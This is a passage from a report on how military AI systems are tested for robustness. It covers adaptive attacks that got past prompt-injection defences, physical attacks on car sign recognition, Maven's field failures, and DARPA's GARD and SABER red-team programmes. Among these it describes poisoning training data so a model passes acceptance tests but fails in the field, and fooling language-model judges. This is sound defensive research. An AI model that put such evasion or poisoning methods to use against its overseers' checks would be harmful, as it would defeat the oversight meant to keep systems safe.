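| A hidden check for injected instructions (MELON) | 76% if the attacker does not know of the check, 95% if they know it fully |

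The defences in the top row let through as few as 1 per cent of a fixed set of attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2 per cent.

The adaptive rates measure success over repeated attempts, because the search could revise its attack after seeing each result. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected subset of cases, at least one person succeeded in every case, while the automatic search succeeded in 69 per cent. In Gray Swan's later competition, 0.5 per cent of attempts against the most resistant model succeeded. The two results are compatible because the later figure counts each attempt separately and includes people of all abilities.

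Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a lot of computing power because, they argue, a defence that can be broken in a day on ordinary hardware is not secure. An intelligence service can have that much computing power too, but it may not see the answers of a system on a closed network. The search that beat the filters received each filter's confidence score after every try, which no enemy of a classified system would get. The 90 per cent figure is therefore a poor forecast for an army's intelligence assistant. But the study does show that a near-zero score on a fixed list of attacks is no evidence of security, since defences with such scores turned out to offer almost no protection. Filters are still worth having because they can stop careless attackers.

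### A different kind of attack

Most defended image models have practised against one kind of attack. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 models against eight kinds, one or two at a time, and measured how well the protection carried over to kinds the model had not met. The unfamiliar attacks included warping the picture, tampering with its compression, and adding computed fog or snow. Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the researchers scored each model against a specialist:

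$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

The numerator is the sum of model *M*'s accuracy under attack *A* at six strengths, *ε₁* to *ε₆*. The denominator is the sum of the best accuracy achieved by training specifically against *A* at each of those strengths. A score of 100 means *M* did as well overall as the best models trained against *A*.

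| Training | Accuracy with no attack | Score against ℓ∞ changes | Average score against six unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4 steps | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Up to 16 steps | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Up to 32 steps | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Every defended model resisted unseen attacks better than the ordinary one, so some protection carried over. Past a certain point, though, more training against one attack made the model less resistant to the others. A buyer who looked only at the ℓ∞ column would choose the 16-step model, although the 4-step model is better at everything else in the table.

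Simulated random snow barely affected the classifiers, but lighter snow with flakes computed to mislead them seriously degraded their performance. An opponent cannot arrange real snowflakes, so the computed version matters only where someone can alter the image file. Even so, passing a test with random snow is no evidence that a classifier can resist deliberate changes that look like snow.

*MultiRobustBench* (2023) later found the same weakness on a larger scale, testing 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved over the years, but every model did worse than random guessing against the attack that hurt it most. This is possible because an attack steers a model towards wrong answers. Judging models by their worst result is harsh, since the worst attack will often be one of the strongest settings, but it is roughly the right measure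 for an opponent who can choose among methods and has seen which one works.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models on random changes, masks, altered objects, corruptions and changes of style. Ten times as much training data cut the success rate of these attacks by 3.2 per cent on average, and a model ten times larger cut it by 13.4 per cent. Some models trained on carefully selected pictures did better than others trained on far more. A drone has to run its model on a small computer, so better-chosen training pictures are probably more practical for it than a larger model.

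### Natural changes in conditions

Testers often imitate bad conditions by adding blur or noise to photographs they already have. Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, asked whether models that cope with such synthetic changes also cope with natural ones, where the new pictures really do come from somewhere else. They argued that the comparison has to allow for ordinary accuracy, because a better model tends to do better on any pictures. The idea can be written as

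$$\rho = a_{\text{new}}-\beta(a_{\text{old}})$$

where *a_old* and *a_new* are the model's accuracy on the familiar and the new pictures, and *β* gives the accuracy on the new pictures that one would expect from a model with that ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model scores 80 per cent on familiar pictures and 70 per cent on new ones. If models that score 80 per cent usually manage 69 on the new pictures, its special training has bought one point of robustness.

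Robustness to synthetic changes predicted robustness to natural ones only weakly, if at all. Training on more diverse data was the only measure that helped with several natural shifts.

Since then, developers have moved to *foundation models*, large models trained on very broad data and then adapted by others. These are more robust, but by less than controlled tests suggest. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compared training from scratch with starting from a pre-trained model. For one small standard network, pre-training raised average accuracy from 62.4 to 81.5 per cent on datasets with artificially controlled shifts, but only from 53.9 to 61.6 per cent on real-world datasets. For a method designed to handle unfamiliar data, the gains were closer, at 23 and 17 points. Simple image defects also still reduce foundation models' accuracy. In *Robustness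 of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), a blur like frosted glass cut one well-known model's accuracy by 9.4 per cent.

The severity of a change matters as well as its type. *CNS-Bench* (2025) gradually increased the severity of each change and recorded when each image-recognition model began to fail. Failures mounted gradually as snow was added, but most came at about the same point when pictures were turned into cartoons. A test at a single level of snow could therefore make two models look equally robust when one would fail much sooner as the snow got heavier.

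Training a classifier against computed attacks prepares it less well for bad weather than training it on bad weather does. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 models and found a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness among models of the same design. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes software that learns how a natural condition alters pictures, so that a classifier can train on the worst of those alterations. In difficult natural conditions, classifiers trained this way beat leading adversarially trained ones by as much as 20 to 30 percentage points. The method requires developers to know which conditions to prepare for, as an army that expects to fight in snow would. There is also some evidence that laboratory robustness carries over to new pictures. Croce and colleagues found that models largely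 kept their resistance to small computed changes when the pictures came from certain other datasets.

### The Air Force's missile detector and Project Maven

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, while its confidence was 90 per cent.

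Military Times overstated the result in 2026 when it wrote that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions". Simpson was describing a test, and there is no report of anyone using the program on operations. The 25 per cent figure is also a spoken estimate, with no published sample size or score sheet.

The false confidence worried Simpson more than the errors did. An officer who trusted the program's stated confidence would expect about 10 wrong answers in every 100 and get 75. Sending only doubtful cases to a human analyst would not help much, because the program would mark few cases as doubtful.

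Project Maven, the US programme behind the Maven Smart System, has had similar trouble. In the best-known comparison with people, which dates from before 2025, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, while analysts with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84 per cent of the time. Two reviews give other figures from *Project Maven*, a 2026 history by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) says that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. *Point, click, destroy* says that models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan did so only 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. It also says that the algorithms struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

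These percentages are hard to compare because they come without the number of objects the software faced, and it is unclear whether "success" means the share of objects present that it found or the share of its identifications that were correct. They also describe older models, so they do not show how well Maven recognises a tank today.

The Maven and Air Force results do not measure adversarial robustness either. Both are cases of distribution shift, since no adversary created the jungle conditions Maven faced and the Air Force itself chose the second sensor. The remedy is to collect pictures from the new place or angle, which is harder for armies than for carmakers because pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are harder to get than pictures of pedestrians. This remedy might not last against an attacker, who would look for another weakness.

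The figures do set a limit on robustness, though. An attacker can always choose to do nothing, so the unaltered scene *x* is one of the options in *A(x)*, the set of things the attacker could turn it into. For pictures drawn from the new conditions *Q*, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}\mathrm{err}(x')\Big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[\mathrm{err}(x)\big]$$

A program that is right 25 per cent of the time from overhead with no opponent cannot do better from that angle when an opponent is trying to fool it, so the supplier's figure of 70 per cent under attack would not apply there. An army about to fight somewhere new should first run an ordinary accuracy test in that place, which is cheaper than an adversarial one.

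### From one model to a whole system

The National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023) summarises four stages of testing that Jane Pinelis, of the Pentagon's AI office, set out at a 2022 workshop. Testers try the model alone on held-out data, then inside the existing system, then with a person using it, and finally in an operational test. Nearly all published research on adversarial attacks stops at the first stage, and the best evidence about the later stages comes from studies of cars.

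*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025) tested printed attacks meant to hide a stop sign or a 25-mile-an-hour speed limit sign from four recent commercial car models. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they computed the patterns on two public AI models, using three methods from earlier papers. They then drove each car past the signs at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons.

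This gave 30 combinations of car, sign, method and public model, with three runs of each. In 28 combinations the attack failed every time, and in the other two it worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent when the original papers tried their attacks on unfamiliar models. The laboratory results did not even put the methods in the right order:

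| Method | Success against unfamiliar models in its original paper | Combinations that fooled a commercial car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | None of 10 |

An attack that fails in all three runs could still have a true success rate as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The failures are convincing as a group, but three runs are too few to show that any one car resists the attack.

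Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory was part of the explanation. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove on. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed the place where it had stood. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might register it, whereas an attack that plants a false sign has to work only once. If an attack has an independent 50 per cent chance at each of ten such moments, hiding succeeds about 0.1 per cent of the time and planting 99.9 per cent. When the researchers rescored earlier hiding attacks to account for memory, some with success rates of 50 to 90 per cent dropped to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

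However, memory does not explain which cars the attacks fooled. They fooled only one car, which had memory, while the only car without memory resisted all six combinations. Differences between the cars' recognition models probably mattered at least as much. The attacks that worked fooled the vulnerable car more reliably than they had fooled academic models, so a commercial product can be either weaker or stronger than a laboratory model.

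The same arithmetic applies to a drone that looks for launchers. If its software keeps a launcher on the map after one good detection, hiding a real launcher with a painted pattern becomes much harder, but passing off a plywood dummy as real becomes easier. An army that worries mainly about wasting missiles on decoys might want the software to drop detections sooner than would an army that worries about missing launchers.

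Studies of automated driving have reached similar results. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested representative earlier attacks in a closed loop, where the car's movements change what its camera sees next. None made the car crash or break a traffic rule. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made a model miss objects more than 70 per cent of the time without affecting the vehicle's behaviour, because tracking and planning software made up for the misses.

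Relying on this robustness would be a mistake. The 2023 study also designed attacks that took the whole vehicle into account, and these did much better. The 2026 paper also cites patches on the road surface that steered cars out of their lane before a driver could react. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), printed speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving. The earlier attacks may have failed mainly because their designers had ignored the rest of the system, in which case the protection lasts only until an attacker studies the whole system.

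When Maven was first used in Somalia, the system performed worse than its model. Manson described the episode to Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The software examined each video frame separately and might find an object in one frame and lose it in the next, so the marks on the screen flickered. It also marked everything it could. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. A memory of earlier frames, like the cars', might have stopped the flicker without any change to the model. Later, after a specialist had worked alongside the analysts and adjusted the display, the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human had seen.

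Putting a model on a weapon adds further problems. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the drones she investigated. Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but they were difficult to fit to many types of drone and arrived late.

### How both sides adapt

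A benchmark tests a fixed defence, usually against a fixed attack. In a war, each side adapts to the other, and this does not always leave the defender worse off. Early in the Russian invasion of Ukraine, Manson says, Maven was not ready for snow or tanks, so the US team gathered new satellite pictures and had the algorithms retrained overnight. By May 2022, according to Kraus, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently sending Ukraine the locations of possible targets, including 267 on its busiest day.

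The opponent in that case was the weather and an army that was not trying to fool Maven, so the failure was easy to see. A deliberate attack may take longer to notice. Suppose an opponent brings out a new pattern every *T* days, and the army needs *n* days to notice it and *r* days to retrain and install the model. The pattern works for a share

$$\frac{n+r}{T}$$

of the time. With 60 days between patterns, 20 days to notice and one night to retrain, the army is exposed 35 per cent of the time. Cutting the time to notice to five days would reduce this to 10 per cent. Faster retraining could gain almost nothing more, so the army would do better to spend its money on checking the model's answers against what troops find on the ground.

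Adaptation also depends on suppliers, because a defence that needs regular updates lasts only as long as the contract for them. After Google left Project Maven in 2019, another company maintained the algorithms that Google had built. Kraus reports that Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended the work.

Making a model more robust can also help attackers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained 36 image models, some normally and some to resist attacks, then used each to compute attacks on other models. The attacks computed on robust models succeeded more often. A company that publishes a hardened model for download may therefore give attackers a better tool against models the company has never seen. The study altered stored pictures by up to 16 brightness steps, twice the usual limit on the CIFAR-10 test, so it does not establish that the advantage would remain if the pictures were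 printed and viewed through a moving camera.

### The National Academies on operational risk

The National Academies' chapter *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, is the fullest public account of these problems for a single armed service. Its committee expected most threats to come through ordinary cyber intrusion, which would give an opponent access to the data, the model or its output. Strong cyber defences would not stop camouflage, concealment and deception, which need no such access.

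The committee concluded that existing research mostly studies attackers with unimpeded access to the model, and that such attacks are unlikely to be practical against the Air Force's protected systems. It found benchmark datasets inadequate for simulating operational attacks, and judged that defences prepared for known attacks do not work against new ones. It also found that researchers poorly understood how attacks affect people and AI working together.

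The chapter's point about access has weakened the most since it was written. The chapter acknowledges that an attack built on a more accessible model may transfer to the protected one, and such an attack is easier to arrange now that the Pentagon runs publicly released models on its classified networks. The judgement on new attacks is a little too strong, because Kang and colleagues measured partial protection, but it is closer to the truth than a supplier's benchmark score.

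The chapter also briefly describes how a model's performance can decay slowly without any enemy action, as landscapes change, dirt builds up on a lens, or a software update slightly alters a sensor's images. The model cannot reliably detect that its input has become unfamiliar. Retraining on fresh operational data corrects for this, but the enemy appears in that data and can manipulate what it contains, so retraining also creates an opportunity for poisoning. The committee called this an inherent trade-off and recommended that the Air Force fund research on how much performance is lost in exchange for robustness under operational conditions.

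### The missing evidence

No public study follows one defence from a benchmark score, through installation in a military system, to that system's performance against a real opponent. The car experiments come closest, but they follow attacks rather than defences and use civilian cars. The Air Force and Maven figures come from military systems but involve no known attack and no particular defence. DARPA plans field measurements in its SABER programme that could fill part of the gap.

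Secrecy partly explains the lack of public field results. Project Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, Kraus notes, and its budget is classified. Armies have a good reason to hide such results, since an enemy could use a published failure rate to decide which systems to attack. Secrecy would also hide a defence that worked, so the lack of public successes is weak evidence that there are none.

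The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot judge the software by its results. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, used records from the monitoring group Airwars to compare alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived there in December 2017. The number of strikes rose from 64 to 153. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, or from about 0.39 to 0.52 per strike. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes. Without knowing which strikes used AI, outsiders cannot separate the software's effect from that of the new rules.

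## Red teams and measures for testing fielded systems

Because there is so little public evidence from war, the closest substitute is to have skilled people attack a real system outdoors and measure how much worse it performs. The attackers are the *red team*, and the people who run the system are the *blue team*. DARPA's first large programme on adversarial robustness attacked models with stored and simulated pictures, while its current one is meant to attack a moving vehicle and a flying drone.

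### GARD and its testbed

DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in 2019. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) quotes the agency describing the field as "increasingly pessimistic" about defences. DARPA (2019) explained that existing defences were built to stop specific attacks chosen in advance. GARD's researchers were to develop defences against broad categories of attack and a theory of why models are vulnerable.

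DARPA's *GARD* describes what the programme left to the public, which is mostly testing tools. Armory is a testbed that runs attacks in set scenarios so that others can repeat the results. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which began outside the programme, gives developers standard attacks and defences. The APRICOT dataset supports research on printed patches, and Google contributed "test dummies", sample defences that each represent a common approach.

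Armory's published baselines include results for one simple defence, JPEG compression, which discards fine detail from each picture and may discard the attacker's changes too. The pictures came from CARLA, a driving simulator. The scores in the table are out of 100 and come from Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* and *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*. Each row covers only 20 pictures or videos.

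| Task and sensor | No defence, no attack | No defence, attack | JPEG, no attack | JPEG, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection from overhead, camera | 65 | 43 | 59 | 40 |
| Detection from the street, camera | 79 | 72 | 74 | 64 |
| Tracking of moving objects, camera | 55 | 48 | 42 | 34 |
| Detection from overhead, camera and depth sensor | 66 | 14 | 70 | 16 |
| Detection from the street, camera and depth sensor | 90 | 50 | 89 | 57 |

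In all three camera-only tests, the defended model did worse than the undefended one, both with and without an attack. Compression alone lowered the tracker's score by 13 points, while the attack lowered the undefended tracker's score by only 7. Compression helped a little against the stronger attack in the last two rows.

The stronger attack cut the overhead camera's score from 65 to 5. The detector missed 80 per cent of objects, up from 29 per cent, and drew 56 false boxes per picture instead of 3. Armory gives no score with a defence in place for this case, because the compression software prevented the attacker from calculating how to change the patch.

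These baselines do not measure the more elaborate defences that GARD's funded teams built. In 2024 Matt Turek, a DARPA official, called those defences "state-of-the-art" and announced that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) had received some of the programme's tools, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. That description ranks them against other defences but does not show how often they work. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, was more cautious in a podcast interview, Open Source Initiative's *Episode 6*. He did not expect any defence to be "perfect forever", and said that developers usually give up some accuracy to gain robustness. He also said that practice was ahead of theory. Nobody has a rule for AI equivalent to the one cryptographers use to relate the length of a key to the security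 it provides.

Later work gives reason to doubt defences that learn what a patch looks like. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) tested two such defences, which find a patch and remove it from the image. Both removed patches that looked like noise but missed one that resembled camouflage. One also blanked out so much of the scene that it made detection harder.

GARD's tests did little to reproduce outdoor conditions. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that the setup for the programme's seventh evaluation pasted patches into finished images. The paper's own tests used a simulator to render the patch as part of the scene, but this still leaves out the effects of printing the patch and photographing it with a real camera.

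### Shared tools for Pentagon testers

GARD's funding ended in 2024, but the Pentagon still uses some of its software. According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, military programmes had been building their own test tools, with little assurance that these would work together. The CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) instead develops shared tools and a common format for connecting models, data and tests.

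JATIC's toolkit for adversarial attacks is HEART, which IBM Research built on ART, according to HEART's *DoD Tutorial*. HEART contains a selection of ART's methods and an application for testers who write little code. In one of HEART's worked examples, an attack reduces a detector's mean average precision to 8 out of 100, and JPEG compression raises it to 27. The attack takes only one step, whereas the PGD attacks in academic tests usually take many, so the defended detector would probably score below 27 against a determined attacker.

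A shared toolkit makes it easy to catch a model that fails under well-known attacks, and it lets two testers compare their results. It cannot replace an expert who studies one particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes how researchers circumvented thirteen peer-reviewed defences by developing separate attacks for each. In most cases they had to work out why the defence might fail, write a new loss function to exploit that weakness, and revise it after each attempt, which a tester who only runs the toolkit's attacks does not do.

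*Ares* (2022), an early attempt to go further, let an attacker and a defender respond to each other in simulation. The attacker always won, and adversarial training slowed it only slightly. The result is weak evidence about attackers without access to the model, a case the researchers left for later work.

### What SABER sets out to test

DARPA launched SABER in March 2025 because attacks demonstrated in the laboratory might not work as well in military operations (DARPA, *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield*, 2025). Bastian, the programme's manager, found that the Pentagon had established procedures for testing its computer networks by attacking them, but no equivalent for AI. The Pentagon also had no test ground for such attacks on AI and no guidelines for certifying an AI red team.

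SABER's red team combines physical, adversarial-AI, cyber and electronic-warfare methods, which it can use in sequence against any of the eight points in Bastian's drawing. For instance, the team might break into a computer to steal a model's parameters, use them to compute a patch, and then print the patch on glare-resistant material and place it beside a track. Bastian's call for proposals also suggests breaking into a store of training data and poisoning it so that a model does badly in one environment but still performs well on test ranges, and so would pass the usual acceptance test.

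Only damage caused through the AI counts, so the red team may alter a model's parameters to make a vehicle steer badly, but it may not take over the steering directly.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Off-road ground vehicle that drives itself | Helicopter-type drone that continues its mission without a human pilot |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal, GPS, lidar and radar | Cameras, perhaps thermal |
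| Where it can be attacked from | Along fairly predictable paths | Any direction |
| Measure of performance | Average speed on the way to a goal | Share of reconnaissance or strike missions completed |
| Programme months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

Each exercise has four experiments, each lasting about a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The first experiment uses existing tools to set a baseline, and the others use whatever the contractors have developed since.

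The call for proposals says that the red team will start without passwords, pre-installed backdoors or the model's parameters. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) instead says that the exercises will try several levels of access, including white-box and black-box. Varying the access is better, provided DARPA keeps the results for each level separate, because it would show how much an attacker gains from a captured drone or a stolen file.

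SABER covers models that classify what sensors detect, but not language models. Even if it succeeded completely, evaluators would learn almost nothing from it about prompt injection in an intelligence assistant.

### Contracts and results so far

DARPA awarded at least three contracts in 2026. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Lockheed Martin won a $4.7 million award dated 1 February, according to BidPulsar, a website that tracks government contracts. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. HigherGov, a website similar to BidPulsar, lists 51 bids for the work and 31 January 2028 as the end date of Lockheed's contract.

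If the programme's 24 months began on 1 February 2026, the ground vehicle's experiments would fall in about June, August and November 2026 and February 2027. The drone's exercise would run from March to November 2027. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026, although on this schedule the red team should have completed three experiments. Many results may never be published, because the work involves secret material and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish.

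### Scoring the red team

SABER scores its red team with a single number:

$$R=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack, so a vehicle slowed to half its normal speed has a *P* of 0.5. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1. The weights *θ* sum to 1 and set how much each part matters. A higher *R* means a more effective red team. DARPA wants *R* to exceed the baseline by 10 per cent in the second experiment, 20 per cent in the third and 40 per cent in the fourth.

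Suppose that the three weights are equal and that the first attack has a *P* of 0.5, a *T* of 0.4 and a *C* of 0.2. Then

$$R=\frac{3}{0.5+0.4+0.2}\approx 2.73$$

If the team later halves both the time and the cost, *R* becomes 3/0.8, or 3.75, an increase of 37.5 per cent. This passes the third target and nearly reaches the fourth, although the vehicle is no slower than before. To reach 40 per cent through damage alone, the team would have to cut the vehicle's speed from half to less than a fifth of normal.

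It is reasonable to reward speed and low cost, because an attack that takes an hour and costs $50 threatens an army more than one that does the same damage after six months in a laboratory. With equal weights, though, an attack can too easily make up for doing less damage by being fast and cheap. This table compares equal weights with weights of 0.8 for damage and 0.1 each for time and cost.

| Attack | *P* | *T* | *C* | *R* with equal weights | *R* with damage at 0.8 |
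|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first attack | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.73 | 2.17 |
| Same damage in half the time at half the cost | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| More damage for the original time and cost | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.53 | 3.85 |
| No effect, but instant and free | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.25 |

With equal weights, an attack that achieves nothing scores higher than one that halves the vehicle's speed. In general, an attack beats doing nothing only if

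$$\theta_P(1-P)>\theta_T T+\theta_C C$$

DARPA's testers would presumably not count doing nothing as an attack, but the same arithmetic would favour weak attacks that need few resources over effective ones that need many. The weights should come from the threat model. Time matters little to an intelligence service preparing for a war several years away, but a great deal to an artillery brigade that has to move tonight. Bastian's call for proposals allows different weights for the two exercises. The testers should fix each set before they see any results, because changing the weights afterwards could by itself produce the required 40 per cent.

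A buyer also cannot use *R* to determine which system is safer. DARPA chooses how to scale time and cost separately for each exercise, so a score of 3 against the vehicle and 2.5 against the drone would not show that the drone was more robust. Within one exercise, *R* can rise by 40 per cent because the attackers have improved, even though the vehicle has not changed.

### An ambiguity in the drone test

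A slide that Bastian presented in March 2025 defines *P* as *N/B*, where *N* is performance under attack and *B* is performance without an attack. But a table on the same slide gives *N* for the drone as the "mission failure rate".

The two definitions give different results. Suppose a drone completes 80 per cent of its missions normally and 40 per cent under attack. If *N* is the success rate, *P* is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. If *N* is the failure rate, *P* is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If a stronger attack cuts mission success to 20 per cent, *P* is 0.25 under the first definition and 1 under the second. Using the failure rate would therefore make *R* fall as the attack got stronger.

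The call for proposals defines *P* as a ratio of performance with and without an attack and states that it lies between zero and one, which fits only the success rate. The slides also describe 1/*R* as a proxy for operational security risk. With *P* defined as in the call for proposals, 1/*R* rises when attacks do less damage or cost more, so a higher value is better for the system's owner.

### What the score leaves out

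Averages can hide rare, severe failures. One attack might slow the ground vehicle by 10 per cent on every run, while another might leave nine runs in ten unaffected and send the vehicle into a ravine at the start of the tenth. Average speed falls by 10 per cent in both cases, so *P* is 0.9 for both, but in the second case the army has lost a vehicle. An attack that hides obstacles could even raise the average speed for a while, because the vehicle would no longer slow down for them.

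The score does not measure whether anyone notices the attack. DARPA plans to experiment with stealth, but two attacks that halve a drone's success rate get the same *P* even if one is obvious within an hour and the other could go unnoticed for months. A week-long experiment is also too short to show how long an army would take to find and correct the fault.

*P* only partly accounts for human response. According to the FAQ, the red team's effectiveness will depend on the decisions of the person supervising the system as well as on the system's own performance. That person might rescue a confused vehicle or make things worse by trusting it. A single *P* combines the supervisor's effect with the system's, so testers would need to record separately how often the supervisor stepped in, how quickly, and whether it helped.

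The blue team's ability to adapt is also missing. Its members will receive feedback, but improving their system's robustness is outside the programme's scope. DARPA could fix much of this without a new formula by publishing *P*, *T* and *C* separately, along with the worst single run and the time to detection.

### Test first, or field first and fix quickly?

DARPA says in *SABER* that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that the Army must make sure it can trust unmanned vehicles before it deploys them in formations alongside soldiers, and that this requires thorough red-teaming.

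Commanders at war, by contrast, have adopted new software quickly. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that technical experts working beside the staff of US Transportation Command prototyped dozens of applications during the campaign against Iran. In *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026), the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credits an AI tool with having "saved a lot of aircraft" in the same war. His judgement is not a controlled comparison, but it does identify a real danger in waiting to field such tools.

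If a tool saves one aircraft a month, a nine-month exercise before fielding means losing nine aircraft that the tool would have saved. The delay is worthwhile only if the exercise prevents a larger loss. To estimate that loss, an army would need to know how likely an enemy is to find and use a weakness, which DARPA says is unknown. DARPA's statement is a reason to measure the risk, but does not by itself justify keeping every tool out of use, because not knowing the risk does not show that it is high.

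The argument for fixing systems quickly is that the faster side gains an advantage. RAND, drawing lessons from electronic warfare, estimated that an army could develop a software patch or other countermeasure in days to weeks, install a software update within hours and train people in weeks. But the time to detect an attack was "highly variable" and depended on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts.

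Fielding a system first and fixing it later suits failures that users can see. When a logistics application proposes an impossible route, somebody complains and an engineer on site can correct it that afternoon. But if a detector ignores every launcher with a particular marking, the operators see no error to report.

SABER's baseline experiment takes about a week and needs only existing tools, so an army could run something similar before fielding a system and carry out the longer exercise while units use it. A week might still be too long in an emergency. Testing before fielding would matter most for weapons and for software that filters out material before analysts see it.

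### When a red team fails to break a system

A successful red-team attack proves that a weakness exists under the test conditions. The weakness may be unimportant if the red team had the model's parameters and the enemy could not get them. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the system may be sound or the team may have missed a weakness.

Let *π* be the probability, before the test, that the system has a serious weakness, and *s* the chance that the red team would find it. If the team finds nothing, the probability that the weakness is there is

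$$\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)}$$

With *π* at 80 per cent and *s* at 70 per cent, the test lowers the estimated probability of a weakness to about 55 per cent, so a weakness is still more likely than not. With an excellent team that finds 95 per cent of weaknesses, the probability would fall to about 17 per cent.

Few organisations know what share of a system's weaknesses their red team finds. They could estimate it by planting weaknesses and counting how many the team finds, much as TrojAI tested its detectors on models with known backdoors. The estimate would be too high if real weaknesses were harder to find than planted ones.

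The choice of attacker greatly affects *s*. In the cases that Nasr and colleagues gave to both people and an automatic search, a tester using only the search would have wrongly passed nearly a third of those that people broke. They recommend giving human red teams the details of any defence, which makes a failure to break it more informative.

Scoring can also go wrong, because testers often use a second language model to judge whether an attack on the first has succeeded. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) cites work in which such a judge missed up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful outputs when the style of the answers changed. Deliberate manipulation could make a judge pass every harmful output. SABER's measures are less exposed to this problem because testers can time a vehicle without relying on a language model.

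A red team's report that its attacks failed is most useful when it states what the team tried, what it knew and how long it had. "No successful attack in four weeks, with full access to the model and a budget of $50,000" would give a commander some reason for confidence against the artillery brigade, which has a few specialists for a month and no current copy of the model. It would give much less against an intelligence service with three years to prepare. The result also applies only to the version tested. An army that retrains its model overnight, as the US team did with Maven in 2022, is then using a model the red team never attacked.

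## Military rules and standards for robustness testing

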